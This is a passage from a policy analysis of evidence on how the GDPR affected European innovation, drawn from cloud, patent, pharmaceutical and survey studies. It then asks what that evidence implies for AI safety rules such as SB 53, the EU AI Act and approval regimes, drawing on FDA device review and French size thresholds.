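Martin and von Grafenstein argue that the cloud study can't be taken as evidence that the GDPR slowed the use of data at all, and they reject the estimate of what the regulation cost. They have three main objections.

One objection is that the GDPR regulates all processing of personal data, including computing. On this view, there is no reason why the law should make storage more expensive relative to computing, and the method doesn't work without such a difference. The objection is right about the law, but some compliance costs do depend mainly on how much data a firm holds. A larger customer database means more deletion requests and more people to compensate after a breach, even if the firm rarely analyses the data.

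If the law also made computing more expensive, the study would understate the cost. Suppose data became 30% more expensive and computing 10%. The ratio of the two prices would rise by 18%, so the method would show an 18% increase for data and none for computing. The firm in the table spends far more on computing than on data, so its total costs would appear to rise by 0.4% when they had actually risen by 1.5%. This objection therefore weakens the estimate, but it does not support the view that compliance was cheap.

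Martin and von Grafenstein add that firms mostly hold back because they believe a use of data is forbidden, or can't find out whether it is allowed. A price increase describes this poorly. If a hospital cancels a research project on its lawyers' advice, it loses the whole project, and no one can tell from its cloud bill what the project was worth.

Their objection about manufacturers is harder to answer. Manufacturers cut storage by 40% and computing by 32%, more than software or service firms, although they handle less personal data and much of it concerns their own staff. Inexperience might explain some of this, since a bank already had privacy lawyers in 2018 and a machine-tool maker may not have. But it is hard to believe that the GDPR affected machine-tool makers more than software companies. The study's own cost estimates are also lowest for manufacturers, which makes their larger cuts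 more puzzling.

Martin and von Grafenstein offer the American AI boom as a rival explanation. Investment in AI more than doubled in the United States between 2018 and 2020 but stagnated in Europe, and AI uses a lot of cloud services. The boom could explain part of the gap, which started small and grew over two years, a pattern that fits both a boom and slow compliance. But training AI models takes a lot of computing, so a boom should have widened the gap in computing at least as much as the gap in storage, and the storage gap was much larger. The study also weights small and large firms equally, so a few heavy users of AI couldn't have produced the result by themselves.

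Rising data costs also seem to explain only part of the drop in computing that the study found. According to its model, the combined cost of data and computing rose by 3.9%, but firms cut their computing by 15%. For cost alone to explain this, firms would have to cut their use by about 4% for every 1% increase in cost, which is an unusually strong reaction. Either something else held back European computing, such as the lack of an AI boom, or firms dropped entire projects for legal reasons that the model doesn't capture.

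The GDPR probably led European firms to store less data than they otherwise would have. The timing fits, and storage fell by more than computing, as we would expect from a law about personal data. But the 26% probably partly reflects the American boom, and the 22% depends heavily on the model. If we apply the formula above to the average falls in storage and computing, with e at 0.4, the price of data rises by 38%. The two averages cover partly different firms, because many used only one of the services. Even that increase would add only 0.9% to the total costs of the firm in the table, so the conclusion that the added costs were small for the average firm is more reliable than any estimate of the cost of data.

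### Patents

If data became harder to use, companies developing AI might have turned to methods that need less of it. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a study that tested this with patents up to 2021. It classed deep learning, which learns from very large datasets, as data-intensive. Data-saving methods included hand-written rules, artificially generated data, and transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a model already trained for another task. After 2017, EU companies' data-saving patents rose by 1.6% and their data-intensive patents fell by 1.5%. Their total AI patents fell by 1.1% after 2018.

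These changes are tiny, and American companies kept a wide lead in both groups. Patents are also a poor measure of AI research, since companies keep many methods secret or publish them. The classification is also outdated, because a startup that adapts a large language model today is using transfer learning and needs little data of its own, but the model's developer needed an enormous amount. The patent study ends before such startups became common, so it doesn't measure whether the GDPR holds them back.

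Frey and Presidente found that the GDPR had no clear effect on the total number of patents, but patents in privacy-related technology rose among non-EU firms in industries that import a lot of IT from the EU. These firms also spent about 7% more on research and lost about 2% of their profits. They may have been developing their own tools because European suppliers had become more expensive or less useful, although the patent result comes from a small part of the sample. The 2022 draft reported a 30% increase in patents among technology firms, but the published version does not include that finding. Much of the extra research may have gone into compliance, which would fit German survey evidence of a shift from new products to modest improvements.

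### Research spending on drugs

Koski's 2025 study gives by far the largest estimate of harm to innovation. It covers 390 pharmaceutical and biotechnology companies from 2013 to 2023, all among the world's or the EU's biggest spenders on research. Koski compared companies based in places that adopted strict privacy laws (the EU and its close neighbours, the UK, South Korea and Japan) with companies based elsewhere, about 90% of them American. Four years after the laws took effect, the first group was spending 39% less on research than the comparison predicted. Drug companies depend on patients' data for research, particularly in clinical trials, so a privacy law could plausibly affect their industry more than most.

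| Companies | Fall in research spending after four years | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 39% | 20% to 53% |
| No foreign affiliates | 63% | 23% to 82% |
| Multinationals | 27% | 10% to 41% |
| Small and medium-sized | 50% | 23% to 68% |
| Large | 28% | 7% to 44% |

Koski concludes that the laws hurt small companies and companies without foreign affiliates significantly more than others. The estimated harm is larger for both groups, but the confidence intervals, calculated here from Koski's standard errors, overlap so much that the differences could be due to chance.

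The timing also makes it harder to attribute the drop in spending to the laws. Spending did not clearly fall in the first two years after they took effect, and the large drops came in the third and fourth years, which for European companies were 2021 and 2022. Koski suggests that a European court ruling of July 2020, which struck down the main legal arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, made the effect worse. The pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation, because it transformed drug research and American companies may have gained more from it than European ones. Koski found no similar decline among makers of food, drinks, cars and industrial goods, which makes a general European slump less likely but doesn't rule out a shock specific to medicine.

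The way companies got into the data may also exaggerate the decline. Koski combined a list of the world's top 2,500 research spenders with a list of the EU's top 1,000, which includes much smaller companies. An American biotechnology company that cut its research could drop off the world list and out of the data, while a similar European company would stay on the EU list. The remaining American companies would then be disproportionately those that had kept growing. This bias would be strongest among small companies, where Koski found one of the largest effects.

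Industry totals are another reason for caution. Koski reports that pharmaceutical research spending in Europe rose 68%, from €27.9 billion in 2010 to €47 billion in 2022, while American spending rose 85%. Large companies do most of this research. If privacy laws had cut their spending by 28%, Europe would have spent about €65 billion without them, an increase of 134%. There is no obvious reason for European spending to have grown so much faster than American spending. The comparison is rough because the totals assign research to the place where it is done, while Koski's study assigns it to the company's home country. Even so, the true effect is probably well below 39%.

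### California's privacy law and voice AI

The study closest to the AI industry concerns the California Consumer Privacy Act rather than the GDPR. The act, in force since January 2020, made it harder for companies to trade personal data. Abis and co-authors (2022) studied how this affected companies that sell voice-AI products, which learn to understand speech from recordings of people talking. Some of these companies could collect recordings from their own large customer bases, while others relied more on outside data.

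Martin and von Grafenstein report that after California passed its privacy law, customer satisfaction improved more at companies with plenty of in-house data, which suggests their products were improving faster. These companies' financial results also improved more, and they invested more. This fits the argument that restricting outside data protects established firms.

However, companies with a lot of in-house data tend to be larger and better known, and the law took effect shortly before the pandemic sent people online. If customers turned to familiar brands in 2020, those companies would have gained even if the law had not changed. The results are also relative, so companies without their own data may still have grown, but more slowly.

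Martin and von Grafenstein argue that the GDPR should have had a stronger effect of this kind because its rules on access to data are stricter. That is reasonable if regulators enforce those rules, but most websites and apps kept sharing data with outside companies after 2018. An AI safety rule would have the same effect only if it restricted the data that developers can obtain. SB 53 does not restrict that data, so the California result is better evidence of how privacy law affects AI companies than of how a disclosure rule would affect them.

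## What firms say in surveys and interviews

Researchers can seldom tell from company accounts and cloud records why a firm dropped a project, but they can ask in a survey. Firms describe a heavier burden than the small changes in profits and costs would suggest, and their answers vary enormously depending on the question.

### Why two German surveys disagree

Bitkom, the association of Germany's digital industry, regularly interviews 500 to 600 companies by telephone, from every sector and with at least 20 employees. *Zwei Drittel der Unternehmen haben DS-GVO größtenteils umgesetzt* (Bitkom, 2019) reports that 14% said innovative projects had failed because of the GDPR in 2019. *One in two companies refrains from innovations for privacy reasons* (Bitkom, 2020) gives a figure of 56% a year later, and by 2023 it was 100%. ZEW, an economic research institute, got much milder answers from German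 firms in 2019. Martin and von Grafenstein report that 35% said the GDPR had complicated innovation, fewer than 5% said it had helped, and 40% saw no effect.

Martin and von Grafenstein suggest that Bitkom's figure rose because the GDPR's effects took time to appear. But Bitkom also changed its survey, from one general question about failed projects in 2019 to lists of project types in later years. The lists appear in two presentations by Dehmel, a Bitkom executive, titled *Datenschutz als Daueraufgabe für die Wirtschaft* (2021) and *Wo steht die deutsche Wirtschaft beim Datenschutz?* (2023).

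| Survey | Project types listed | Firms with at least one affected project | Data pools affected | AI projects affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | None | 14% | – | – |
| 2020 | 4 | 56% | 41% | 31% |
| 2021 | 11 | At least 86% | 54% | 36% |
| 2023 | 8 | 100% | 59% | 34% |

(The AI column includes big data in 2020 and 2021.)

A longer list gives a firm more chances to say yes. If 30% of firms had trouble with each type of project, independently of the other types, the share reporting trouble with at least one would be 1 − 0.7<sup>n</sup> for a list of n types. That is 76% for four types, 94% for eight and 98% for eleven. The same firms tend to have several problems, so lengthening the list raises the share by less than this, but it could still account for much of the rise.

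The last two columns are a better guide because they follow the same kind of project over time. Trouble with data pools, which combine data from several sources or partners, became clearly more common. Trouble with AI hardly changed. Some of the increase is probably real, since the pandemic pushed firms towards new digital tools and the European court ruling of July 2020 made it harder to send data to the United States. (The 59% for data pools sometimes appears as a 2025 figure, including in the text of Bitkom's *Ten Years of GDPR* (2026), but the chart there ends in 2023.)

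The 100% is hard to take literally. In May 2023, Bitkom's *Fünf Jahre DS-GVO* (2023) reported that 60% of companies had ever stopped plans for an innovation because of data protection. Less than five months later, every company in the other survey reported a project that had failed or that it had not started within the past twelve months. The share of firms affected in one year can't be larger than the share ever affected. The autumn answers may have included ideas that nobody had seriously planned. Bitkom's *Datenschutz wird immer öfter zur Innovations-Bremse* (2025) reported that the share that had ever stopped such plans had reached 70%, but a cumulative share tends to rise over time even if the law gets no harder to follow.

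In 2019, Bitkom's figure was lower than ZEW's, so the gap can't easily be blamed on Bitkom's campaign for looser data protection rules. ZEW's question should get more yeses because it also covered projects that the law had complicated but not stopped. The difference between the questions is a weaker explanation for the 2020 figures on AI, because Bitkom got the higher figure despite asking about a worse outcome. ZEW found that 13% of firms in the information economy said the GDPR had hindered or prevented their use of AI, while Bitkom found that 31% of firms had seen AI or big data projects fail.

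The choice of respondents may partly explain this. In 2019 and 2020 Bitkom interviewed the person responsible for data protection at each firm, usually a data protection officer, managing director or head of IT. A data protection officer knows which projects ran into legal trouble, but may not know whether a project would have made money or was already struggling. In 2023, 58% of Bitkom's respondents said that colleagues mostly saw them as a brake or a worrier, and only 40% said that colleagues involved them in projects early.

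A sponsor's interests can also bias results in the GDPR's favor. For *Ein Jahr nach DSGVO-Start*, the consultancy Capgemini surveyed companies a year after enforcement began. Among firms that considered themselves compliant, 92% said the GDPR had given them a competitive advantage and 76% reported higher revenue. In Bitkom's 2019 survey, only 25% of firms saw any benefit to themselves. Capgemini's figures exclude the large majority of firms, which were still struggling to comply, and well-run companies may both comply early and grow faster.

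### Complaints compared with sales

Blind, Niebel and Rammer used ZEW's data to study what firms sold rather than their opinions. Martin and von Grafenstein summarise the study's results, which cover 2019 and 2020. Total innovation did not fall, whether measured by sales of new products or by savings from new processes, but it shifted towards incremental innovations, which are new to the firm but not to the market. Sales from these rose by 1.8%, while sales from radical innovations, which nobody had sold before, fell by 0.9%. Smaller and younger firms, service firms and those selling to other businesses drove the shift.

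Martin and von Grafenstein call the effect small, which depends on whether they mean a fall of 0.9% or 0.9 percentage points. If a firm gets 5% of its revenue from radical innovations, the first would reduce that share to 4.96% and the second to 4.1%, a drop of almost a fifth. Even a small fall could matter if it lasted and compounded, but two years of data are too few to tell whether it did.

In these results, firms' complaints also predicted little about how their sales changed. Among firms that said the GDPR had hampered innovation, sales from incremental innovations rose by 1.6% and sales from radical ones fell by 1.2%, both close to the averages for all firms. Firms that complained did slightly worse on radical innovation, as we would expect if the complaints were sincere, but the difference is only 0.3 percentage points.

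Firms may be complaining about losses that don't show up in sales data. A company that abandons an idea before launch loses no existing sales, and the product might have taken years to succeed. Martin and von Grafenstein think firms may have valued the radical innovations they gave up more than the modest improvements they made to comply.

### Small firms, legal work and non-compliance

In Bitkom's *Data Protection in the German Economy* (2026), based on 603 interviews from the summer of 2025, 97% of firms called the effort of data protection high. Because nearly every firm gave this answer, it doesn't show which firms suffer most, and "high" could mean two days a month or a tenth of the budget. In company accounts, Frey and Presidente could no longer detect an effect on profits from 2019 on, yet 69% of Bitkom's respondents said in 2025 that the work had increased over the past year. One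 possible explanation is that the work is growing but is still too small a share of costs to show up in profits.

Bitkom also leaves out firms with fewer than 20 employees, which excludes most young startups. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) included firms of that size in a survey of 4,900 companies. More than three quarters of all firms surveyed reported high to extreme effort in complying with the GDPR, and nearly a quarter of those with up to 19 employees called the effort extreme. DIHK ran the survey to inform its lobbying before the EU's 2024 review of the GDPR, and firms with complaints about the law may have been more likely to respond.

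Larger firms report having done more to comply. In 2021, 90% of German companies with at least 500 employees told Bitkom that they had fully or largely implemented the GDPR, compared with 86% of those with 100 to 499 and 58% of those with 20 to 99. Small firms may find compliance harder, but those that have implemented only some of the rules may also have paid less than the full cost of complying.

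Decarolis and Firullo (2025) emphasize this second possibility in *Unlocking growth*. They interviewed experts from firms of various sizes and industries, and concluded that larger firms bear the full cost of the GDPR while some smaller competitors escape it because regulators watch them less closely. Amazon, which has received some of the largest GDPR fines, paid for the research and has an interest in this conclusion, although Decarolis and Firullo state that the views are their own. The conclusion may still be right, and Bitkom's figures on implementation fit it, but interviews can't measure how many small firms escape the cost or how much they save. If many do, the GDPR would harm small firms' ability to compete less than its text implies, at least where business customers don't check compliance themselves.

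The interviews are more useful for understanding what the costs consist of. Decarolis and Firullo found that the greatest and most persistent expense was working out what the law meant and applying it to daily operations, rather than buying technology. Economists who measure storage or software costs would miss most of that expense. Bitkom's larger sample only partly supports this finding. When asked what took the most effort in 2025, 73% of firms named documentation and 57% named clarifying the legal requirements, but 69% named technical implementation.

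An AI safety rule with vague duties could create the same continuing legal work. A rule that required the same few documents each year would probably create less, even if the initial cost were similar.

### Blaming the right law

Managers who say that the GDPR stopped a project may have the wrong law in mind. Decarolis and Firullo point out that everyday problems with cookie banners and online advertising come mainly from the ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 EU law. Amending the GDPR alone would not remove them. Martin and von Grafenstein describe a similar case in Finland, where research using medical registries did not suffer after the GDPR took effect but did after a 2020 national law on reusing health data. A Finnish researcher asked in 2021 about the burden of data protection could easily have blamed the GDPR for the national law's effects.

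Firms also do more than the law requires. In 2025, 62% of Bitkom's respondents said German companies were overdoing data protection for fear of breaking the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein describe economists at a large European public institution who wanted to collect prices from websites. They had to accept limits that made their data worse, in case they accidentally collected personal data from product reviews. The lost research was a real effect of the GDPR as people understood it, but clear guidance might have prevented it without any change to the law.

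Bitkom's surveys suggest that such uncertainty is common. In 2023, firms blamed unclear rules more often than specific requirements for every type of affected project, including data pools (37% to 22%). This is among the more useful survey results for designing AI rules because it separates a burden that better drafting could reduce from one that comes with the rule's purpose. However, firms may overreport unclear rules because that is more comfortable than admitting they wanted to do something illegal.

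### AI firms and plans to leave

Answers about AI are even more mixed. In 2025, 59% of German firms told Bitkom that European data protection was an international advantage for AI development, and 36% called it a disadvantage. Yet 69% said data protection made it hard to train AI models on enough data, up from 42% in 2023, and 63% said it drove companies that develop AI out of the EU. At least 22% must have said both that data protection was an advantage and that it drove these companies away.

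Cao and Kretschmer's study of 11 large American financial companies offers some support for the idea that the GDPR can give companies an advantage. Five years after it took effect, the companies more exposed to it had invested more in AI and produced more AI innovations that raised revenue. But companies with large European businesses may simply be stronger, and with so few firms, one or two could create the pattern. Martin and von Grafenstein add that these companies could tidy up their data because of European law and then exploit it under looser American rules, which few European startups can do.

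The 63% figure is weak evidence that AI companies are leaving. Bitkom asked firms from all sectors, most of which presumably don't develop AI, about what other companies are doing. A data protection officer at a machine-tool maker may have answered based on reading that AI startups are moving to California, so the figure measures how widely people believe this. Asking founders whether they plan to relocate would give better evidence, though such plans often change.

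Bitkom's surveys contain one example of plans that firms apparently did not carry out, though these plans concerned moving data rather than companies. In 2019, about 6% of the firms surveyed used outside contractors in Britain to process personal data, and 84% of these intended to stop after Brexit. Two years later, about 18% of the firms surveyed were sending personal data to Britain. The samples differed, and the later question also covered data sent to business partners and sister companies, so the increase may not be real. But the surveys show no sign of the widespread withdrawal that firms had planned. The plans may have been sincere when firms reported them, because firms expected Brexit to create a legal barrier, which the EU largely removed in June 2021 by approving data transfers to Britain.

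Statements about leaving because of the EU AI Act also depend on future law. Most of its duties for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later, so startups and investors can report only what they expect, and they know that threatening to leave might help soften the rules. Firms also predicted the effects of the GDPR poorly. In 2016, 25% of Bitkom's respondents thought it would make their business processes more complicated; by 2025, 81% said it did. Capgemini's respondents were instead too pessimistic, if we believe their answers, since only 28% of firms had expected a competitive advantage before enforcement began.

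Once the AI Act's duties apply, firms may struggle to separate its costs from those of other laws. Bitkom already complains that the GDPR, the AI Act and the Data Act (an EU law on sharing data) impose overlapping reporting duties. Researchers could learn more by surveying the same startups before and after December 2027 and checking whether those that planned to leave have moved, and where.

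## How AI safety rules differ from the GDPR, and closer precedents

Reviewers of the GDPR literature agree that the law harmed many firms, but disagree about how large the harm was and whether better privacy was worth it. The GDPR evidence applies far better to some AI safety rules than to others, because the rules differ in whom they cover and what they restrict. Medical device regulation is a closer precedent for approval rules, and French labour law is a closer precedent for size thresholds.

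### Three verdicts on the GDPR

Johnson concluded in 2023 that researchers had mostly found harm from the GDPR, especially to smaller and more data-dependent firms, but called the evidence on innovation somewhat mixed. AI startups told researchers that the law had made them create new positions, shift resources and delete data. Yet startups with European customers protected data in much the same way as those without. Another study found that buying AI companies became more profitable after the law. Johnson also warned that economists had documented the law's unintended consequences and perhaps neglected the intended ones.

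Martin and von Grafenstein were harsher in 2026, concluding that the GDPR was having a significant negative impact on innovation in Europe. They had planned to call their review "Much Ado about Little?" because they expected modest effects. They reached their conclusion even though they rejected some of the best-known evidence for it, including the app and cloud studies. They also found serious flaws in a study that linked the GDPR to a move of clinical trials out of Europe. The study grouped EU countries with non-EU countries whose privacy laws the EU had recognised as adequate, and it didn't account for the pandemic. Trials fell in the recognised countries but only levelled off in the EU, which is hard to explain if the GDPR was the cause.

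CNIL's *GDPR* (2025), a concept paper by France's data protection regulator for an academic event, gives the most favourable assessment. It argues that compliance costs are real but may be smaller than industry claims, and that few researchers have tried to measure the benefits. Most studies cover digital businesses such as online advertising, which depend heavily on personal data, so their results would overstate the costs elsewhere. CNIL enforces the GDPR and has an interest in this conclusion. It also misreads a key study, citing Frey and Presidente for a profit loss of "only" 2.1% among technology firms in the EU, although their published study left out EU firms.

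The factual disagreement is largely about how much weight to give surveys. Martin and von Grafenstein acknowledge that most measured effects are small. They still consider the total harm significant because so many firms report abandoned projects, and because most of the measurements end by about 2021 while the harm may build up over time. This view fits ZEW's surveys of German information-economy firms, in which the share that said the GDPR hindered or prevented their use of AI rose from 13% in 2020 to 24% in 2024. But many more firms were trying to use AI by 2024, so the share could have risen even if the law had not become more restrictive.

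Weak enforcement and high compliance costs can exist in the same country if they affect different organisations, though CNIL argues that they can't. Martin and von Grafenstein cite a Scandinavian medical research group that reported spending more time on GDPR compliance than on research during a three-year project. Meanwhile, online tracking, the practice that worried the public most, continued with little change.

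Better data would not settle everything, because the reviewers also have different values. CNIL doesn't count it as a loss when a law stops innovation that harms people. Martin and von Grafenstein think the GDPR gives too much weight to individual privacy and too little to society's interest in new technology. A study that measures only costs can't show whether the law was worthwhile, but surveys can roughly estimate how much people value privacy. Johnson cites one in which Polish university students said they would pay about €6.50 a month, or €78 a year, for four of the GDPR's data rights. If all 450 million or so EU residents felt the same, the rights would be worth about €35 billion a year. That is nearly twice the €18.1 billion that Demirer and colleagues estimated firms lose because data is more expensive. Both figures are uncertain, because the students didn't have to pay and the cost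 estimate leaves out fixed costs.

Martin and von Grafenstein disagree about the remedy. Martin, a political scientist, wants legislators to relax the restrictions on collecting, using and sharing data. Von Grafenstein, a legal scholar, argues that the law already permits much of what firms believe it forbids, such as most statistical research without consent, and would focus on removing legal uncertainty. If von Grafenstein is right, a government could reduce the harm from AI rules by writing the duties more clearly, whereas Martin's view implies that it would have to weaken them.

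### Which GDPR findings carry over

The table compares the GDPR with one example of each type of AI safety rule.

| | GDPR | Disclosure rule (SB 53) | Broad-duty rule (EU AI Act, high-risk systems) | Approval rule (MONITOR Act) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Nearly all that handle Europeans' data | A few developers of very large models | Many, including startups | Developers of advanced models |
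| Input restricted | Personal data | None | Mainly staff time, for paperwork | Time before release |
| Cost relative to total spending | Small on average, higher for small firms | Very small | Probably high for small firms | Small for testing, possibly large for delay |
| Clarity of duties | Broad principles | Clear documents and deadlines, few standards for content | Detailed but untested | Depends on the test criteria |
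| Penalty | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide revenue | Up to $1 million per violation | Fines, with lower limits for small firms | Mainly a blocked release |
| Enforcement | Weak at first, and uneven | By one state, using published documents | By national regulators, mostly not yet begun | Built in, since release needs clearance |
| Harm prevented | Misuse of personal data | Catastrophes | Unsafe products and unfair decisions | Catastrophes |

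The biggest difference is which companies the rules cover. The declines in venture deals, app launches and new British firms mostly involve small companies that had to comply with the GDPR themselves. Few startups have any duties under SB 53, so these findings are weak evidence against a disclosure rule, unless customers or investors pass the burden on to startups. They are much stronger evidence about the AI Act's high-risk rules, which will cover many startups directly.

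Several other findings, such as websites' preference for large suppliers, depend on restrictions on data, which SB 53 doesn't impose. A rule requiring approval would make companies wait instead, and the GDPR studies contain almost no evidence about how much waiting harms them.

The cost of complying with a disclosure rule is also small compared with the cost of training a leading AI model. In a 2020 survey that Johnson cites, 74% of small and mid-sized organisations said they had spent more than $100,000 on GDPR compliance, which is more than 2% of revenue for a firm with $5 million in revenue. If a lab that spends $2 billion a year paid 20 people $500,000 each to write its safety plan and report incidents, the total would be $10 million, or 0.5% of its spending. This weakens the argument that a disclosure rule's fixed costs would shut out challengers, as long as the rule covers only developers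 that already spend on this scale.

Judging by the German surveys, unclear duties added to the cost of the GDPR. SB 53 sets deadlines and lists what to publish, so a developer should need less legal advice to work out what it requires. The AI Act's high-risk duties are more like the GDPR's, because a small firm may have to decide whether its product counts as high-risk before it can start on the documentation.

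SB 53's maximum fines are far smaller relative to revenue than the GDPR's, so we should expect less of the defensive caution seen at foreign websites with few European visitors. An approval rule puts more at stake than a fine does, because a developer can't sell a model that fails the test.

The GDPR's effects are a poor guide to an approval rule in particular, because the two would be enforced differently. Under the GDPR, firms could wait to see how strict their regulator was, and regulators varied widely. By September 2022, Spain had issued 39% of the publicly known fines. A developer can't wait and see in the same way under a ban on unapproved releases. If an approval rule slows companies down, the effect probably won't fade within months the way the GDPR's effect on websites did.

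AI safety rules and the GDPR also aim to prevent different harms. Economists can ask people what privacy is worth to them, but the benefit of preventing a catastrophe depends on how likely it was without the rule. Suppose a rule costs developers and users $1 billion a year and a catastrophe would cause $500 billion in damage. The rule pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points a year. We can't learn from studies of the GDPR whether it would, and even a large measured cost to startups wouldn't show that such a rule was a mistake.

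### Approval rules and medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) review of medical devices is a closer precedent for approval rules, because companies can't sell a high-risk device, such as a pacemaker, until the FDA approves it. In *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, Stern (2017) found that the first device of a new kind spent 7.2 months (34%) longer in review than later ones. Stern estimated that a delay this long adds at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market.

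An earlier version of the study, in Stern's *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (2014), covers 847 devices in 249 categories that companies submitted between 1977 and 2007. It also shows that going first is not always a disadvantage. Among 693 new drugs, the earlier ones in each disease group tended to be approved slightly faster, with each later place adding about 2% to approval time. For devices, each later place cut approval time by about 1%.

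Stern tested whether the first device takes longer to review because the FDA has to learn how the technology works, by studying devices that were new to the FDA's classification but not to its scientists. The agency approved the first implantable defibrillator, which corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. From 1997 it put some redesigned models, such as those with two electrodes in the heart, into new categories. The first device in a new category still faced a longer review, although the FDA had understood the basic technology for years.

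The delay seems to come instead from uncertainty about what evidence to submit and how to judge it. According to Smith School of Business' *Counting the Costs, and Opportunities, of Medical Tech Regulation*, a summary of a talk by Stern, after the FDA published formal guidance for nine kinds of device, approval times for later entrants fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months. Some of that drop may have happened anyway, because an agency often writes guidance once it has learned how to review a product. The drop still supports von Grafenstein's view that governments can cut the cost of a rule by making it clearer.

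Small companies were less likely to be pioneers. The share of financially constrained firms was 25% to 52% lower among pioneers than among followers. If 40% of followers were short of money, for example, about 19% to 30% of pioneers would be. A long review could explain this gap by deterring companies that can't afford to wait. But pioneering also requires more research and testing, which small firms might struggle to pay for even without a regulator. Stern collected the financial data only for makers of heart and circulatory devices, so the pattern may not hold for makers of other devices.

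AI models currently resemble medical devices more than drugs, because developers and governments have not settled on a set of tests for them. The leading labs are usually the first to reach a new level of capability, so they would bear most of the pioneer's delay. Competitors could then follow through a process that the regulator had already worked out, which would help them catch up. A small lab with an original kind of model would be worse off than a leading lab, because it would face the pioneer's delay with less money.

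The same delay would also matter more for AI. If approval takes 7.2 months longer, a device that sells for ten years loses about 6% of that time, while a model that competitors surpass after a year loses 60%. But an AI review could be much shorter than a medical one because it wouldn't have to assess years of clinical evidence. Stern's data include only devices that won approval, so they leave out projects that companies abandoned because of the process.

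### What happened when the FDA relaxed its rules

In *Regulating the Innovators*, Rogers (2025) studied medical devices that the FDA moved to lighter review. The agency sorts devices into three classes. Class III devices generally need clinical evidence and formal approval, which cost an average of $75 million in a survey of 204 mostly young companies. A company usually has to show that a Class II device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. Most Class I devices need little more than registration.

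Rogers used difference-in-differences to compare 12 device types that moved from Class III to II, and 56 that moved from Class II to I, with similar types that did not move at the time. The groups had followed similar trends beforehand, and companies found it hard to predict which devices the FDA would reclassify, so this comparison is more reliable than one between Europe and the United States.

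| Outcome | From Class III to II | From Class II to I |
|---|---|---|
| Patents | Up by at least 140% | Up by 62%, but statistically uncertain |
| New firms | Up by 600% | Up by 72% |
| Prices of procedures using the device | No clear change | Down by 32% |
| Serious safety incidents | No clear change | Down |

After the FDA moved device types from Class III to Class II, companies with the least experience of FDA reviews submitted about 850% more new devices, compared with about 50% more for the most experienced. Small companies also increased their patenting the most. This is strong evidence that a demanding approval process can protect established firms.

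The percentages are large partly because the starting numbers were small. A 600% increase in new firms means going from 0.1 a year to 0.7 for each device type. In *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, Fiedler reports that in an earlier draft's results, each device type gained about 15 patents a year, from a base of 8, and 2.3 new devices a year, from a base of 0.5.

Some results have also changed between versions. ProMarket's *For the FDA, Fewer Regulations Can Create Safer Products* (2023) reported that moves from Class III to II attracted 1,000% more new manufacturers and cut procedure prices by about 35%. In the 2025 version, the increase in new manufacturers is 600%, and prices fall only after moves from Class II to I. That fall is 32% when an AI language model matches devices to medical procedures, but about 13% when human medical coders do the matching.

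The most surprising result is that serious incidents fell after the FDA stopped reviewing Class II devices. Hospitalisations linked to the devices fell by 61% to 71% relative to the comparison groups. Rogers argues that FDA clearance had partly shielded manufacturers from lawsuits, and that they became more careful when they lost that protection. Safety improved most at large companies, which had the most to lose in court, while small ones could escape large claims by going bankrupt. An approval rule for AI could therefore weaken developers' incentives to be careful if passing the government's test protected them from liability.

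But Rogers's results don't support abolishing reviews for new technology. The FDA moved established devices that it already considered less risky than others in their class. Rogers found that moving younger device types to lighter review tended to make outcomes worse. The estimated effect on safety changed from harmful to beneficial once a device type had been on the market for about 30 years for moves from Class III to II, and 63 years for moves from Class II to I. The most capable AI models are far younger than that, and their developers are still discovering how they fail. The results better support an approval rule that plans for lighter review of familiar models but keeps stricter tests for new ones.

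Testing before release can also help a market grow, because buyers may avoid a risky product they know nothing about. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town compared medical devices in the United States with those in the EU, which required less testing. In a 2015 version of the paper, they estimated that American testing requirements were close to the best level and that more testing before release could raise the value of the EU market to its participants by 20%. These estimates depend on an economic model of how buyers learn about quality. Businesses can try an AI model cheaply and switch if it disappoints, so they may need a regulator's test less than a surgeon does. But businesses can't easily check for rare, catastrophic failures.

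Europe has since made its device rules stricter. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, the claim that the resulting delays reduce innovation was based largely on companies' own statements until 2026, much like many complaints about the GDPR.

### Size thresholds and French labour law

SB 53 and the RAISE Act exempt most developers by applying only above certain thresholds, but companies may avoid growing past them. French companies face a similar choice at 50 employees, when they must create a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, set up a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. France has an unusually large number of companies just below this size.

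Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen (2023) asked in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* whether the threshold also discourages innovation. An earlier draft used data on more than 150,000 firms from 1994 to 2007, according to ITIF (2021). The share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Because that drop might only mean that unambitious firms stay small, the researchers also looked at how firms responded when their export markets grew. Such growth normally leads firms to innovate more, but it had much less effect on those just below the threshold.

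Using an economic model, Aghion and colleagues estimated that the rules have the same effect as a 2.6% tax on profits and reduce innovation across the economy by 5.7%. This would lower annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. An earlier version of the study, summarised in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, put the fall in innovation at 5.4% and attributed four-fifths of that fall to firms innovating less, rather than to fewer firms starting or growing. The rules also affect larger firms, because they earn less from growing further.

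The harm was limited to incremental innovations because their gains could be smaller than the cost of crossing the threshold. For example, a firm with 49 employees and a profit of €1 million might have an idea that would earn another €20,000 but require two more workers. Crossing the threshold would cost it about €26,500, or 2.6% of its new profit, so it would drop the idea. If the idea would earn €500,000, the firm would go ahead and pay about €39,000. In the German evidence on the GDPR, by contrast, radical innovation fell and incremental innovation rose. The GDPR applied to firms of every size, so firms couldn't avoid it by staying small, and many had to modify their existing products to comply.

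An AI developer just below a threshold could react like the French firms. It might stop training a model at 0.9 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, or split its business to keep revenue below $500 million. But it would do so only if the duties cost more than the extra growth was worth. If SB 53's plan and reports cost $10 million a year, a developer at the revenue threshold would spend 2% of its revenue on them, which is enough to delay a small expansion but unlikely to stop a company that expects to double in size. An approval rule with the same threshold could have a much larger effect, because crossing it could delay a product by months.

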